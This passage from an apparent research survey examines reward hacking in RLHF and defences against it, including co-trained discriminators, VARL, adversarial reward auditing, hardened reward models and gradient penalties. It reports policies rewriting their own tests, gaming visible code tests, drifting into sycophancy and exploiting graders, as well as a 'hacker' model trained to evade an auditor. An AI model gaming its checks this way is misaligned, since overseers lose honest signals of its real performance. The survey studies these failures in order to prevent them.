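| 2 | 1.52 | 80 | 1.79 |
| 4 | 2.14 | 321 | 3.59 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 2,009 | 8.96 |

The gold scores are in standard deviations, so ten stages would make the average response about nine standard deviations better than the starting policy's average, which is hard to believe. The $k$-fold peak doesn't depend on the shape of the curve, because the calculation assumes that every stage can repeat the first one's gain.

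Gao and colleagues state two assumptions behind the formula. The first is that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same from stage to stage. But a policy that has already improved has less room to improve, and its responses may be so similar in quality that labelers struggle to rank them. The second is that distances add, which holds if every stage moves the policy in the same direction. If the stages moved it in unrelated directions, their KL divergences would add instead, and $k$ stages of length $d/k$ would cover a total distance of only $d/\sqrt{k}$.

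The formula is also unreliable for short stages, because the fitted curve is far too steep at its start and each refresh returns the policy to that part of the curve. With a million stages, it predicts a gold score of 13 at 20 nats. Gao and colleagues therefore expect the formula to fail below some minimum distance per stage. They also point out that refreshing doesn't change the $\alpha$ term, so it wouldn't reduce the losses from selecting on random noise in the scores.

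### Refreshing a model of preferences

The first evidence for updating the reward model predates RLHF on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games while continually collecting comparisons of the agents' latest behavior. When they collected all the comparisons at the beginning instead, the agents did poorly. In Pong, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same volley endlessly. The agents started from random play, so early comparisons could reveal little about how a competent agent would behave. A fine-tuned language model changes much less during training, so freezing its reward model should do less damage.

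Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried to update a reward model without collecting new comparisons, which are expensive. They started with about 75,000 old comparisons and a small 345-million-parameter GPT-2 policy. Before each of two rounds of PPO, they selected the 2,000 comparisons whose responses were closest in style to the policy's current responses and trained the reward model further on those. The four selection rules they tested differed in whether the preferred response, the rejected one or both had to be close.

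A language model judged the resulting policies on 1,000 prompts. The four versions won 50% to 56% of the time after one round, and 53% to 59% after two, against a policy whose reward model had trained on 2,000 random comparisons. Against a policy whose reward model had trained on all 75,000, they won only 36% to 40% of the time after one round, while after two rounds two versions won 55% and the other two won 41%. Krishna and Sahoo acknowledge that two rounds with such a small model can't establish much, and that they had no human ratings.

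Their method also can't supply judgments missing from the old comparisons. If a policy starts producing a kind of response that appears nowhere in the old data, the nearest old comparisons may be unrelated to why the reward model overrates it.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct comparison of a frozen critic and a co-trained one on a language task. The researchers were studying distillation, which trains a smaller student model to imitate a larger teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and they had access only to its written answers. The students were Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

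In their method, Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), the student is the generator and a copy of it with a scalar output is the discriminator $D$. For a teacher response $y_t$ and a student response $y_s$ to the same prompt, the discriminator minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(y_s)\big)$$

This is R3GAN's relativistic loss, with the teacher's response in place of the real image. The student trains on $D(y_s)$ as its reward using group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt (eight here) and reinforces those that score above the group's average. After each student update, the discriminator trains on the same new responses.

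The full run makes three passes through 200,000 prompts. In the first, the student learns by supervised training on the teacher's responses while the discriminator learns to tell the two models apart. The student and discriminator then train against each other for the other two passes.

For the comparison, Chi and colleagues gave a student the same supervised pass, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two passes. They then trained the student against the frozen discriminator. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with responses of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. They saw no reward hacking with the co-trained discriminator. They describe that run as stable for thousands of steps, although their setup gives about 2,400 steps, a third of them warm-up.

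A small difference in length may have started the problem. Students with only supervised training averaged 318 to 329 tokens per answer, slightly fewer than the teacher. A discriminator could have learned that longer answers are more likely to be the teacher's. If frozen, it would keep rewarding length after the student had passed 329 tokens, but if co-trained, it would soon learn that very long answers came from the student. The published results fit this explanation but don't test it.

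The comparison is weaker evidence about ordinary reward models than it may appear. The KL penalty was very weak, at $\beta = 0.001$, so it did little to stop the student from exploiting the frozen discriminator. The discriminator had also learned to detect one particular student's responses, a skill that loses its value as soon as the student changes. Human preferences don't change with the policy, so a reward model should stay useful for longer.

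Co-training didn't keep response length constant either. On the main test set, the five students trained with GAD averaged between 372 and 439 tokens per response, longer than the teacher and their starting models. Chi and colleagues saved a copy of the student every 50 steps and reported the one with the best score among those with an acceptable response length, which could hide some drift in the final results.

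Most of the scores came from GPT-4o, which wrote its own answer to each prompt and then rated the student's answer against it. GAD beat supervised training on the teacher's responses for all five students on all four test sets. On the main set, the largest student scored 52.1 and the teacher scored 51.7. If GPT-4o favors longer answers, as many reward models do, part of the gain may come from length. Human ratings provide some independent support, since in almost every comparison raters preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30% of the time.

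The warm-up turned out to matter a great deal. The table gives GPT-4o scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student.

| Training | Main test set | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 49.2 | 48.3 |
| Full GAD | 50.8 | 50.0 |
| GAD without the student's warm-up | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| GAD without the discriminator's warm-up | 49.0 | 47.7 |

Without a warm-up, the student starts out so different from the teacher that the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and Chi and colleagues think this makes the feedback less useful. Without the discriminator's warm-up, adversarial training left the student slightly worse than supervised training alone did.

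A larger discriminator, with 7 billion parameters to the student's 3 billion, lowered the main score from 48.9 to 47.8. Raychev and colleagues had found that judges larger than the policy can give better results, but their judges were fixed rather than trained against the policy. The paired loss helped, as it had in R3GAN; with the standard discriminator loss, the same student scored 47.9.

### Multiplying a verifier by a discriminator

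A discriminator can also work alongside another reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine one with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by running tests on code. Their method is called VARL, for verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer is

$$R = v \cdot D$$

where $v$ is 1 if the answer passes the verifier and 0 otherwise, and $D$ is the discriminator's probability that the answer came from a set of demonstrations. An answer that fails gets nothing, however much it resembles a demonstration.

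The clearest experiment used a verifier with a deliberate flaw. In Countdown-Code, the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target, then returns one file with its solution and another with the test that checks it. Its instructions are to leave the test unchanged, but the training reward runs whatever test the model returns, so it can pass by rewriting the test. A separate gold reward runs the original test. The demonstrations came from another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which cheated by rewriting the test in 10% of them.

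A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the verifier alone soon stopped doing the arithmetic and edited the test instead. With VARL, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%, nearly as high as when training on the gold reward, and the model cheated in only 1% of cases. Cheating began to spread around step 30 but then fell to almost nothing. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the model.

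The mathematics of an ideal discriminator makes this plausible. Let $\rho(z)$ be the probability of some feature $z$ among the demonstrations and $\pi(z)$ its probability among the policy's passing answers. The expected reward is then the pass rate multiplied by

$$A = \sum_z \frac{\rho(z)\,\pi(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi(z)}$$

which reaches its maximum of one half when the two distributions match. Suppose the only feature is whether the answer cheats. A policy that always cheats passes every time, but $A$ is $0.1/1.1$, so its expected reward is 0.09. A policy that never cheats has $A = 0.9/1.9$, or 0.47. At 20% accuracy its expected reward is also 0.09, and at 60% it is 0.28. The verifier alone would pay the cheating policy 1 and the honest ones 0.2 and 0.6.

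This calculation doesn't explain why cheating fell as low as 1%, because an ideal discriminator wouldn't push cheating below its rate in the demonstrations. Perhaps the policy had almost stopped sampling cheats by then. The setup was also favorable, since the discriminator was given both files and 90% of the demonstrations were honest. Damani and colleagues caution that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking.

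Adding the two rewards worked much worse here than multiplying them, because a cheating answer still gets a full point from the verifier even if the discriminator scores it at zero. The choice made little difference on the bug-fixing task, where the verifier had no such flaw to exploit.

KL penalties did not prevent cheating on Countdown-Code. The model trained on the verifier cheated more than 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.001$ and $0.01$, as it did with no penalty ($\beta = 0$). Damani and colleagues explain that the penalty works token by token, and a cheating answer can reuse many ordinary tokens. The size of the penalty also matters. If the starting model cheated in 10% of its answers, a model that always cheated would have a KL divergence from it of only $\log 10$, or 2.3 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$, that would reduce the reward by 0.023 points, while cheating can raise it from 0.2 to 1.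 The penalty would need to be about 35 times stronger to cancel the gain.

The other two tasks tested whether a discriminator preserves qualities that a verifier ignores. In bug fixing, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from 22,000 faulty programs with human corrections. Training on the verifier alone produced many correct programs, but the model rewrote the faulty ones from scratch despite instructions not to. VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% with edits about as small as those people made. A model trained on the discriminator alone also made small edits but didn't become more accurate, so correctness was evidently much harder to learn from the demonstrations than style.

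In story writing, the "verifier" was a frozen language model that compared each story with a human one, so its verdicts reflected its own preferences. Training on those verdicts alone produced an ominous tone in more than half the stories, compared with 10% of human ones, and 30% were overwritten. VARL kept the stories more varied and closer to human ones. Its win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as scored by a different, stronger judge. Training on the verdicts alone raised the win rate slightly more, so keeping the variety meant a slightly smaller gain.

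### Live musical accompaniment

Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a discriminator alongside the policy to restore variety. Their model plays chords to a melody as a musician performs it, without knowing which notes come next. Several frozen reward models score how well the chords fit the melody, and fixed rules penalize faults such as long silences. A policy trained on these rewards learns to repeat a few safe chords. One musician who played with an earlier system of this type complained that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

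Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that learns to distinguish the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator isn't given the melody, so it evaluates only whether the chords are realistic. The table shows results on test melodies. Harmony is the share of the time the melody note belongs to the current chord, and variety is an estimate of the effective number of distinct chord patterns.

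| Chords from | Harmony | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator recovered most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. Across three training runs with different seeds, the gain in variety was much larger than the differences between runs, but the gain in harmony was only about as large as those differences.

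Twelve experienced musicians also played with the new model, the supervised one and the earlier system. They gave the new model the highest average ratings, and rated it significantly higher than the earlier system on speed of adaptation and their sense of control. However, the earlier system had also trained on less data and without a bonus for randomness, so the discriminator may not account for the whole difference.

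The discriminator didn't prevent every exploit. When Wu and colleagues removed the rule-based penalties, the policy learned to produce chord sequences that broke the required format and weren't valid music. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed this. Doubling the weight of the discriminator's reward reduced the harmony score to 0.456 and didn't increase variety.

### Old GAN stabilizers in new training loops

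All three methods slow the discriminator down or prepare it in some way, as GAN developers learned to do.

| Method | Warm-up | Later discriminator updates | Use of older samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One pass through the data for both networks | At every step | None |
| VARL | 20 steps for the discriminator alone | Only if its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80% | Half of each batch |
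| Music | One discriminator update per five policy updates, for 200 policy updates | Only if the policy has recently fooled it often enough | None |

A discriminator that is too accurate can leave a policy with almost nothing to learn from, although the reason differs from the vanishing gradient in image GANs. The policy learns from differences between the scores of its own responses. If the discriminator scores all of them almost exactly zero, a slightly better response gets almost no extra reward. VARL's threshold prevents this by pausing the discriminator until the policy catches up.

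VARL uses sample buffers to counter forgetting. A discriminator trained only on the latest responses can lose its ability to detect a fault that the policy stopped producing long ago, and the policy can then start producing it again. Damani and colleagues therefore keep two buffers of passing answers, one with the most recent and one with a random selection from the whole run, and draw half of each batch from each buffer.

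Even with these measures, the story experiment showed something like the circling of the Dirac-GAN. VARL's discriminator normally reads short summaries of the stories' plot, style and tone. When it read the full stories instead, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between longer and shorter during training. The verifier's reward was also lower than with summaries. Damani and colleagues say they reduced the instability of adversarial training through engineering effort but didn't eliminate it.

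*Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Generative Reward Modelling* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, not one of the Zhang teams above) describes an earlier attempt with fewer safeguards. It simply alternated between training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model and training a discriminator against it. On a question-answering dataset, progress slowed sharply after 200 iterations and then stopped. The model had learned to write short answers, but its sentences made less sense than those of the original GPT-2.

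The music experiment is the best evidence of how often a critic needs updating. Its discriminator was updated 40 times during the warm-up and only 27 times in the remaining 800 of 1,000 policy updates, or about once in 30. The policy didn't collapse, even though the critic was frozen most of the time. BigGAN, by contrast, collapsed as soon as its developers lowered the discriminator's learning rate. The music policy learned slowly, from scores alone, and was also trained on other rewards, so it probably needed more time to find and exploit an error in the discriminator.

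Infrequent updates aren't always enough. Fifteen rounds of retraining on fooling images failed to protect a digit classifier, but each round allowed a long search against a fixed network. Protection presumably depends on how far the policy can move between updates, and Wu and colleagues used the policy's success to trigger updates.

### Do repeated rounds keep helping?

In *Fake it till You Make it*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing whether later rounds of training repeat the first one's gain. Their reward model, GAN-RM, learns to separate 500 attractive target images from an image generator's current output. It then ranks ten images for each prompt, and the generator trains on the best and worst with DPO. For the next round, they retrain the reward model on the improved generator's images.

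| Generator | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 72.06 | 66.20 | 64.98 | 63.61 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 62.83 | 62.36 | 62.13 | 61.95 |

The numbers are FID scores (lower is better). The first round produced 69% of the total improvement for the older generator and 53% for the newer one. If the assumption behind the $k$-fold peak held here, each round would have produced a third. The test is indirect, since FID isn't a gold reward and nobody controlled how far each round moved the generator. The comparison also lacks a run with a frozen reward model, so it doesn't show how much of the later improvement came from retraining the reward model.

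### Free labels and what they reward

Co-training on this scale is possible only because the labels don't come from people, who could never label comparisons fast enough. In each of its two adversarial passes, GAD compares eight student responses with the teacher's response for each of 200,000 prompts. That makes 3.2 million comparisons, almost 50 times as many as in Stiennon and colleagues' summarization dataset.

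If each discriminator update in the music experiment used one full batch of 384 sequences, the whole run needed about 26,000 generated samples, and human labelers have judged datasets of that size. It is unknown whether a few well-timed updates would also be enough for a large language model, which has a much wider range of possible exploits.

The more serious limitation is that a discriminator trained on these labels rewards likeness to its reference text. Once the policy matches that text perfectly, an ideal discriminator gives every response the same score, which leaves the policy no signal for improving further. If a student model found the correct answer to a question its teacher usually got wrong, the discriminator could learn to score that answer lower because it shows that the student wrote the response. This is acceptable in distillation, where the goal is imitation, but usually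 not in RLHF.

With Stable Diffusion 1.5, GAN-RM scored better using 500 unlabeled target images than an earlier method did using a million human preference labels. With Stable Diffusion XL, a stronger generator, the earlier method scored higher on all three automatic measures of human preference, including ImageReward (1.033 versus 0.893). Target images help most when they are clearly better than what the generator already makes. Liu and colleagues warn that poor target images would weaken the reward model.

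VARL avoids part of this problem because the verifier, rather than the discriminator, determines correctness. The policy can then solve problems that the demonstrations don't, while the discriminator constrains its style. But tasks such as giving advice have no verifier. When a language model's judgment replaces the verifier, as in the story experiment, the policy again has a critic it can exploit.

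Refreshing a preference model avoids the limits of imitation, because each new comparison can favor a response better than any so far. But refreshing can only correct the reward model's departures from the labelers' judgments. Suppose 60% of labelers prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. An accurate reward model would learn that preference, and with a weak KL penalty, the policy could learn to give the confident wrong answer almost every time. A new reward model trained on fresh comparisons from the same labelers would learn the same preference. It would also predict their new comparisons well, so checking it against them would not reveal the problem.

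## Experiments that harden the reward model before it is frozen

Retraining a reward model during the run requires a steady supply of human comparisons. Some researchers instead attack the reward model before policy training begins, train it to resist the attacks, and then freeze it. Many attacks need no new human labels, because if scrambling a response or inserting an irrelevant sentence raises its score, the reward model has made an error.

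### Training on corrupted responses

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studies reward models alongside the models that search engines use to find and rank passages. Most of its attacks start with a response that people rejected and edit it step by step, keeping the edits that raise its score most. These attacks succeed if the edited response outscores the preferred one within 512 edits. Another attack inserts an unrelated sentence into a preferred response and succeeds if the score rises at all.

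Training uses milder versions of these attacks. For a response $y$, the training code makes a corrupted copy $\tilde y$ with a single change and adds the penalty

$$w\,\max\{0,\; r(x,\tilde y) - r(x,y)\}^2$$

where $w$ sets the penalty's strength. A copy that scores half a point too high costs $0.25w$, and a copy that scores lower costs nothing. The reward model can therefore still mark a response down for a misspelling, which it couldn't do if training forced the two scores to be equal. The full method also shifts the token embeddings slightly in the direction that increases the loss, as robust image classifiers do with pixels.

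The table shows how a 3-billion-parameter reward model fared on 100 prompts. The average number of edits counts a failed attack as 512.

| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Random misspellings and word changes | 93.3% succeed, 98 edits | 62.7% succeed, 276 edits |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradient | 95.3%, 94 edits | 64.7%, 272 edits |
| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3%, 49 edits | 97.0%, 83 edits |
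| One inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Training helped least against plausible substitutions, which produce the most readable text and so come closest to what a fluent policy might write. They were also the only attack in the table that the training didn't include.

For the RLHF test, Tamber and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter Llama policies against reward models of the same size, with $\beta$ set to 0.01 or 0.02. A language model compared the answers that the policies gave to 1,774 prompts.

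| Reward model | $\beta$ | Wins against the policy from the ordinary reward model | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-strength adversarial training | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium-strength adversarial training | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
| High-strength adversarial training | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| High-strength adversarial training | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

All four advantages are statistically significant but small, averaging 0.07 to 0.10 points on a scale from −2 to 2. The hardened reward models also tended to keep policies closer to the starting model, with the lowest KL divergence per token at high strength. A slope limit that only shrank every score by the same factor would have had no effect, because the training algorithm rescales the rewards in each batch.

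Tamber and colleagues point out that high-strength training worsened the reward model's held-out loss but still produced a better policy than the ordinary reward model did. However, the loss rose only from 0.157 to 0.158, and for the 3-billion-parameter reward model it fell from 0.184 to 0.182. It is safer to conclude that this kind of hardening barely changes held-out loss in either direction.

The experiment also does not show how much exploitation the hardening prevented. Training against the ordinary reward model still improved the policy, which beat the starting model in 55.5% of comparisons at $\beta = 0.01$ and lost in 39.2%. These runs may therefore have ended before serious overoptimization began, and Tamber and colleagues had no human ratings or gold reward to locate where the policy's true quality peaked.

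### Adversarial Reward Auditing

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, leave the reward model unchanged and train a second critic to recognize when a policy is exploiting it. Adversarial Reward Auditing (ARA) has two stages. In the first, a language model called the hacker searches for responses that the frozen reward model overrates, while a small network called the auditor learns to detect them. The auditor receives the activations from the reward model's last hidden layer and outputs $A(x,y)$, its estimate of the probability that the response is genuinely good. The hacker maximizes

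$$r(x,y) + 0.5\log A(x,y)$$

minus a KL penalty. An output of 0.9 from the auditor costs the hacker 0.05 points, and an output of 0.1 costs 1.15, so the hacker gains by finding exploits that the auditor misses.

The auditor needs examples of exploits, but some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. Beigi and colleagues pick out suspicious ones with the score

$$S = (1-C)\,G$$

$G$ measures how far the hacker's response outscores the preferred human-labeled response, as a multiple of the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures how closely the direction from the rejected response to the hacker's response, in the reward model's activations, matches the direction from the rejected response to the preferred one. When $G = 2$, $S$ is 0.2 if the directions nearly agree ($C = 0.9$) and 1.8 if they hardly agree ($C = 0.1$). A response that is excellent in an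 unfamiliar way could also get a high $S$, so the auditor may learn to penalize some real improvements.

This first stage resembles training with a co-trained critic and uses similar stabilizers, including a warm-up, a store of old exploits, and a pause in the auditor's updates whenever the hacker falls behind. In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train a new policy on the reward

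$$r(x,y)\,A(x,y)^\gamma$$

with $\gamma$ at 2 or 3. In one test, genuine and exploitative responses had nearly equal reward model scores, but the auditor's average output was 0.89 for the genuine ones and 0.21 for the exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, these outputs multiply the reward by 0.79 and 0.04. The formula requires positive rewards, since shrinking a negative score towards zero would raise it. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a developer would first have to shift or rescale them.

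Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of exploitation on three language models, including sycophancy (abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees) and code gaming (passing the visible tests without solving the problem). They compared ARA with several defenses, including Adv-RM, a method by Bukharin and colleagues that retrains the reward model on responses that an ensemble disagrees about. They also retrained the reward model on the hacker's responses and ran RLHF without an auditor. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B.

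| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Summary length (tokens) | Code gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble average | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
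| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA kept almost all of PPO's gain in helpfulness while removing most of the added sycophancy. It was less effective against code gaming, which remained almost five times as common as before RLHF.

Beigi and colleagues attribute ARA's lead over the retrained reward model to the auditor's continuous protection, whereas they describe retraining as a one-time repair. But the auditor's weights are also fixed during RLHF, so both defenses are frozen critics. A more likely explanation is that the auditor trained against a hacker that kept adapting to it, while the retrained reward model learned from finished examples. The auditor also had extra information, because Beigi and colleagues checked its examples of good responses against measures of true performance on each task.

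Exploitation learned on one task carried over to others. A hacker trained only on code gaming raised the sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained only on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The defense transferred less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy reduced average summary length from 347 to 178 tokens, and one trained on length reduced sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%. The sycophancy auditor reduced code gaming only from 61.3% to 48.2%, about what a KL penalty alone achieved with Llama 2. Detection scores for transfer between code gaming and the other two tasks ranged from 0.55 to 0.62, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An auditor may therefore give little protection against exploits unlike those it was trained on.

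### A new attacker against a finished defense

Neither experiment shows that the hardened critic would withstand a policy that searches for new exploits. Beigi and colleagues froze the auditor, reasoning that ordinary RLHF should put less pressure on it than the hacker it had already faced, which was built to evade it. But the final policy's KL penalty was half as strong as the hacker's (0.05 against 0.1), which gave it more freedom in that respect. Training a second hacker against the finished auditor would have tested their claim directly, but they didn't do this.

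A policy can exploit even a fairly accurate auditor. The auditor's error rates on high-reward responses were between 4.4% and 8.6%, and a policy needs to find only one error that raises its reward, even one as rare as the strange responses in the earlier one-in-10,000 example.

The measured benefit of adversarial training also depends on how hard the attacker searches. Tamber and colleagues found this with a retriever, a model that finds relevant passages. Adversarial training against random edits reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 9% when the search was short, but only from 99.7% to 78% when they allowed 16 times as many candidate texts. A developer who had run only the short search would have greatly overestimated the protection.

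A defense against one attack can fail against another. In models that rerank search results, stronger training against random edits tended to make attacks that insert sentences more effective. Larger models and more training data don't reliably help either. Tamber and colleagues attacked three Skywork reward models, each trained on 26 million comparisons. Random edits succeeded 86% of the time against the 1-billion-parameter model, 57% against the 3-billion one and 84% against the 8-billion one. Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models tolerated more optimization, but the policies in their study produced mostly fluent text, whereas these attacks could turn a response into nonsense.

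### Have researchers tried GAN slope limits?

A non-exhaustive literature search found no experiment that applies spectral normalization, a gradient penalty on the input or any other explicit Lipschitz bound to an RLHF reward model. The closest use of spectral normalization is in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023), which applies it to the value network, which estimates future reward, of an agent that learns partly from a simulation of its environment. The paper argues that the network's slope needs limiting only where the simulation is uncertain, and it proposes adversarial training as a more local alternative.

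Tamber and colleagues' training on shifted embeddings comes closer to a slope limit on a reward model. If $m$ is the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. For a small shift of size at most $\epsilon$, the worst possible loss is approximately

$$-\log\sigma(m) + \epsilon\,\sigma(-m)\,\|\nabla m\|$$

so the training does penalize a steep slope. But the factor $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.5 when the scores are equal to 0.05 when the lead is three points. The penalty almost disappears for pairs that the reward model already ranks confidently, and it applies only near the training responses. Used alone, this method reduced the success of random edits from 93.3% to 89.0% and of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 92.7%. Tamber and colleagues didn't test it separately in RLHF, so its contribution to the better policies is unknown.

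Other methods only resemble a limit on the reward model's slope. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) penalizes jumps in the score from one token to the next within a response. This reduced noise in the model's token-by-token predictions, but it doesn't bound the difference in score between two separate responses. *ODIN* (2024) trains one output for length and another for quality, then uses only the quality output in RLHF. It normalizes the weights of both outputs, but does so to stop the quality output from shrinking to zero.

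*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) limits how large the reward can get. A lower ceiling reduced reward hacking in much the same way as a stronger KL penalty. The most effective reward functions rose quickly at first and then leveled off, so the policy gained little from raising an already high score. Such a function keeps the ranking of responses, so it reduces what the policy gains from a wrong ranking but does not correct it.

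### A gradient penalty on the policy

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the penalty on the policy instead. If $\phi$ denotes the policy's weights and $J(\phi)$ its average reward, training maximizes

$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\|^2$$

This favors solutions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. To compute the update, the algorithm takes the gradient, moves the weights a tiny step along it, takes the gradient again and uses the difference between the two gradients. One update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the responses.

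The argument for this penalty also depends on a Lipschitz bound, but one on true quality. If two similar responses can differ only slightly in true quality, a large gap between their scores must be an error. Ackermann and colleagues prove that

$$\text{excess loss} \ge 2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P$$

where $P$ is the share of the policy's response pairs that lie within distance $\delta$ of each other but have scores more than $K$ points apart, and $L$ bounds how fast true quality changes. Excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. If $L\delta$ is 0.1, $K$ is 2 and a tenth of the pairs qualify, the excess is at least 0.025. The penalty is supposed to steer the policy away from such pairs. Ackermann and colleagues prove this only for a policy with continuous, normally distributed actions, and they acknowledge that distance between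 texts is hard to define.

The results are stronger than the theory. In the first test below, GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the training comparisons and judged the answers. In the second, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model graded mathematics answers during training, and the table reports true accuracy on GSM8K. The policies were Qwen 2.5 models.

| Training | Win rate, 0.5B | Win rate, 1.5B | Win rate, 3B | Accuracy, 0.5B | Accuracy, 1.5B |
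|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy learned to satisfy the grader and almost stopped solving the problems. In the 0.5-billion-parameter policy's run, the gradient grew as this kind of exploitation began, which suggests that developers could use gradient size as a warning.

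The warning could fail for exploits that aren't sharp. Suppose a reward model gives an extra point to any answer that contains an apology. Once the policy apologizes every time, small changes to its weights barely affect that bonus, so the gradient is small even though the policy is fully exploiting the flaw. Ackermann and colleagues caution that their method might favor such flat but wrong solutions, although they didn't observe this.

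### Ensembles and information bottlenecks

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models. The developer can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computing resources this takes by giving one network several outputs. It also cites earlier work in which penalizing disagreement did no better than taking the lowest score.

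Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared all three rules with their own reward model, InfoRM, in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. InfoRM compresses each response into a short, noisy internal code. Training keeps information that predicts human preferences and penalizes any other information in the code, which should remove irrelevant features that a policy could exploit. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the InfoRM policy's answers and how often it preferred the ensemble policy's on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. The remaining comparisons were ties.

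| Language model | Against the average score | Against the lowest score | Against the average minus disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 43.2% to 21.2% | 37.5% to 23.8% | 40.3% to 23.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.8% to 20.8% | 51.7% to 18.2% | 46.5% to 19.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 33.2% to 24.3% | 42.6% to 20.2% | 42.1% to 20.4% |

InfoRM beat the ensembles in every comparison. The strongest ensemble rule depended on the language model. Taking the lowest score worked best with Llama 2, and averaging did with the other two. InfoRM didn't always beat an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty. With Qwen on harmlessness prompts, it won 29.7% of comparisons against that model and lost 37.8%.

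Miao and colleagues found that exploitative responses usually have internal codes far from those of the supervised model's responses, so they then added a penalty for that distance. This turned the Qwen result into a win, 33.9% to 27.1%. Like ARA, the penalty relies on signs of exploitation inside the reward model, but it needs no hacker to produce examples. One drawback is that it can lower the reward of a good response that is unusual.

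In tests by Beigi and colleagues, InfoRM reduced sycophancy on Llama-3.1-8B to 43.7%, compared with 49.8% for the averaged ensemble and 36.4% for ARA. InfoRM's helpfulness score, 65.2, was the lowest of any RLHF method they tried. Both comparisons come from ARA's developers, so an independent test could rank the methods differently.

Ensembles have a more basic weakness, since their members usually learn from the same comparisons. Disagreement can reveal an error that only some members make, but if labelers consistently favored agreeable answers, every member will overrate those answers and the members will disagree little. Beigi and colleagues give this as the reason Adv-RM, which relies on disagreement to find adversarial examples, did less well against sycophancy and code gaming.

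## What developers report from large-scale training

Most experiments on exploitation used small models, short runs or artificial critics. Developers of larger systems sometimes describe their own training, but these reports rarely establish causes. Developers seldom train a second copy without the change in question, usually change several things at once, and choose what to publish.

### Why GANs lost ground

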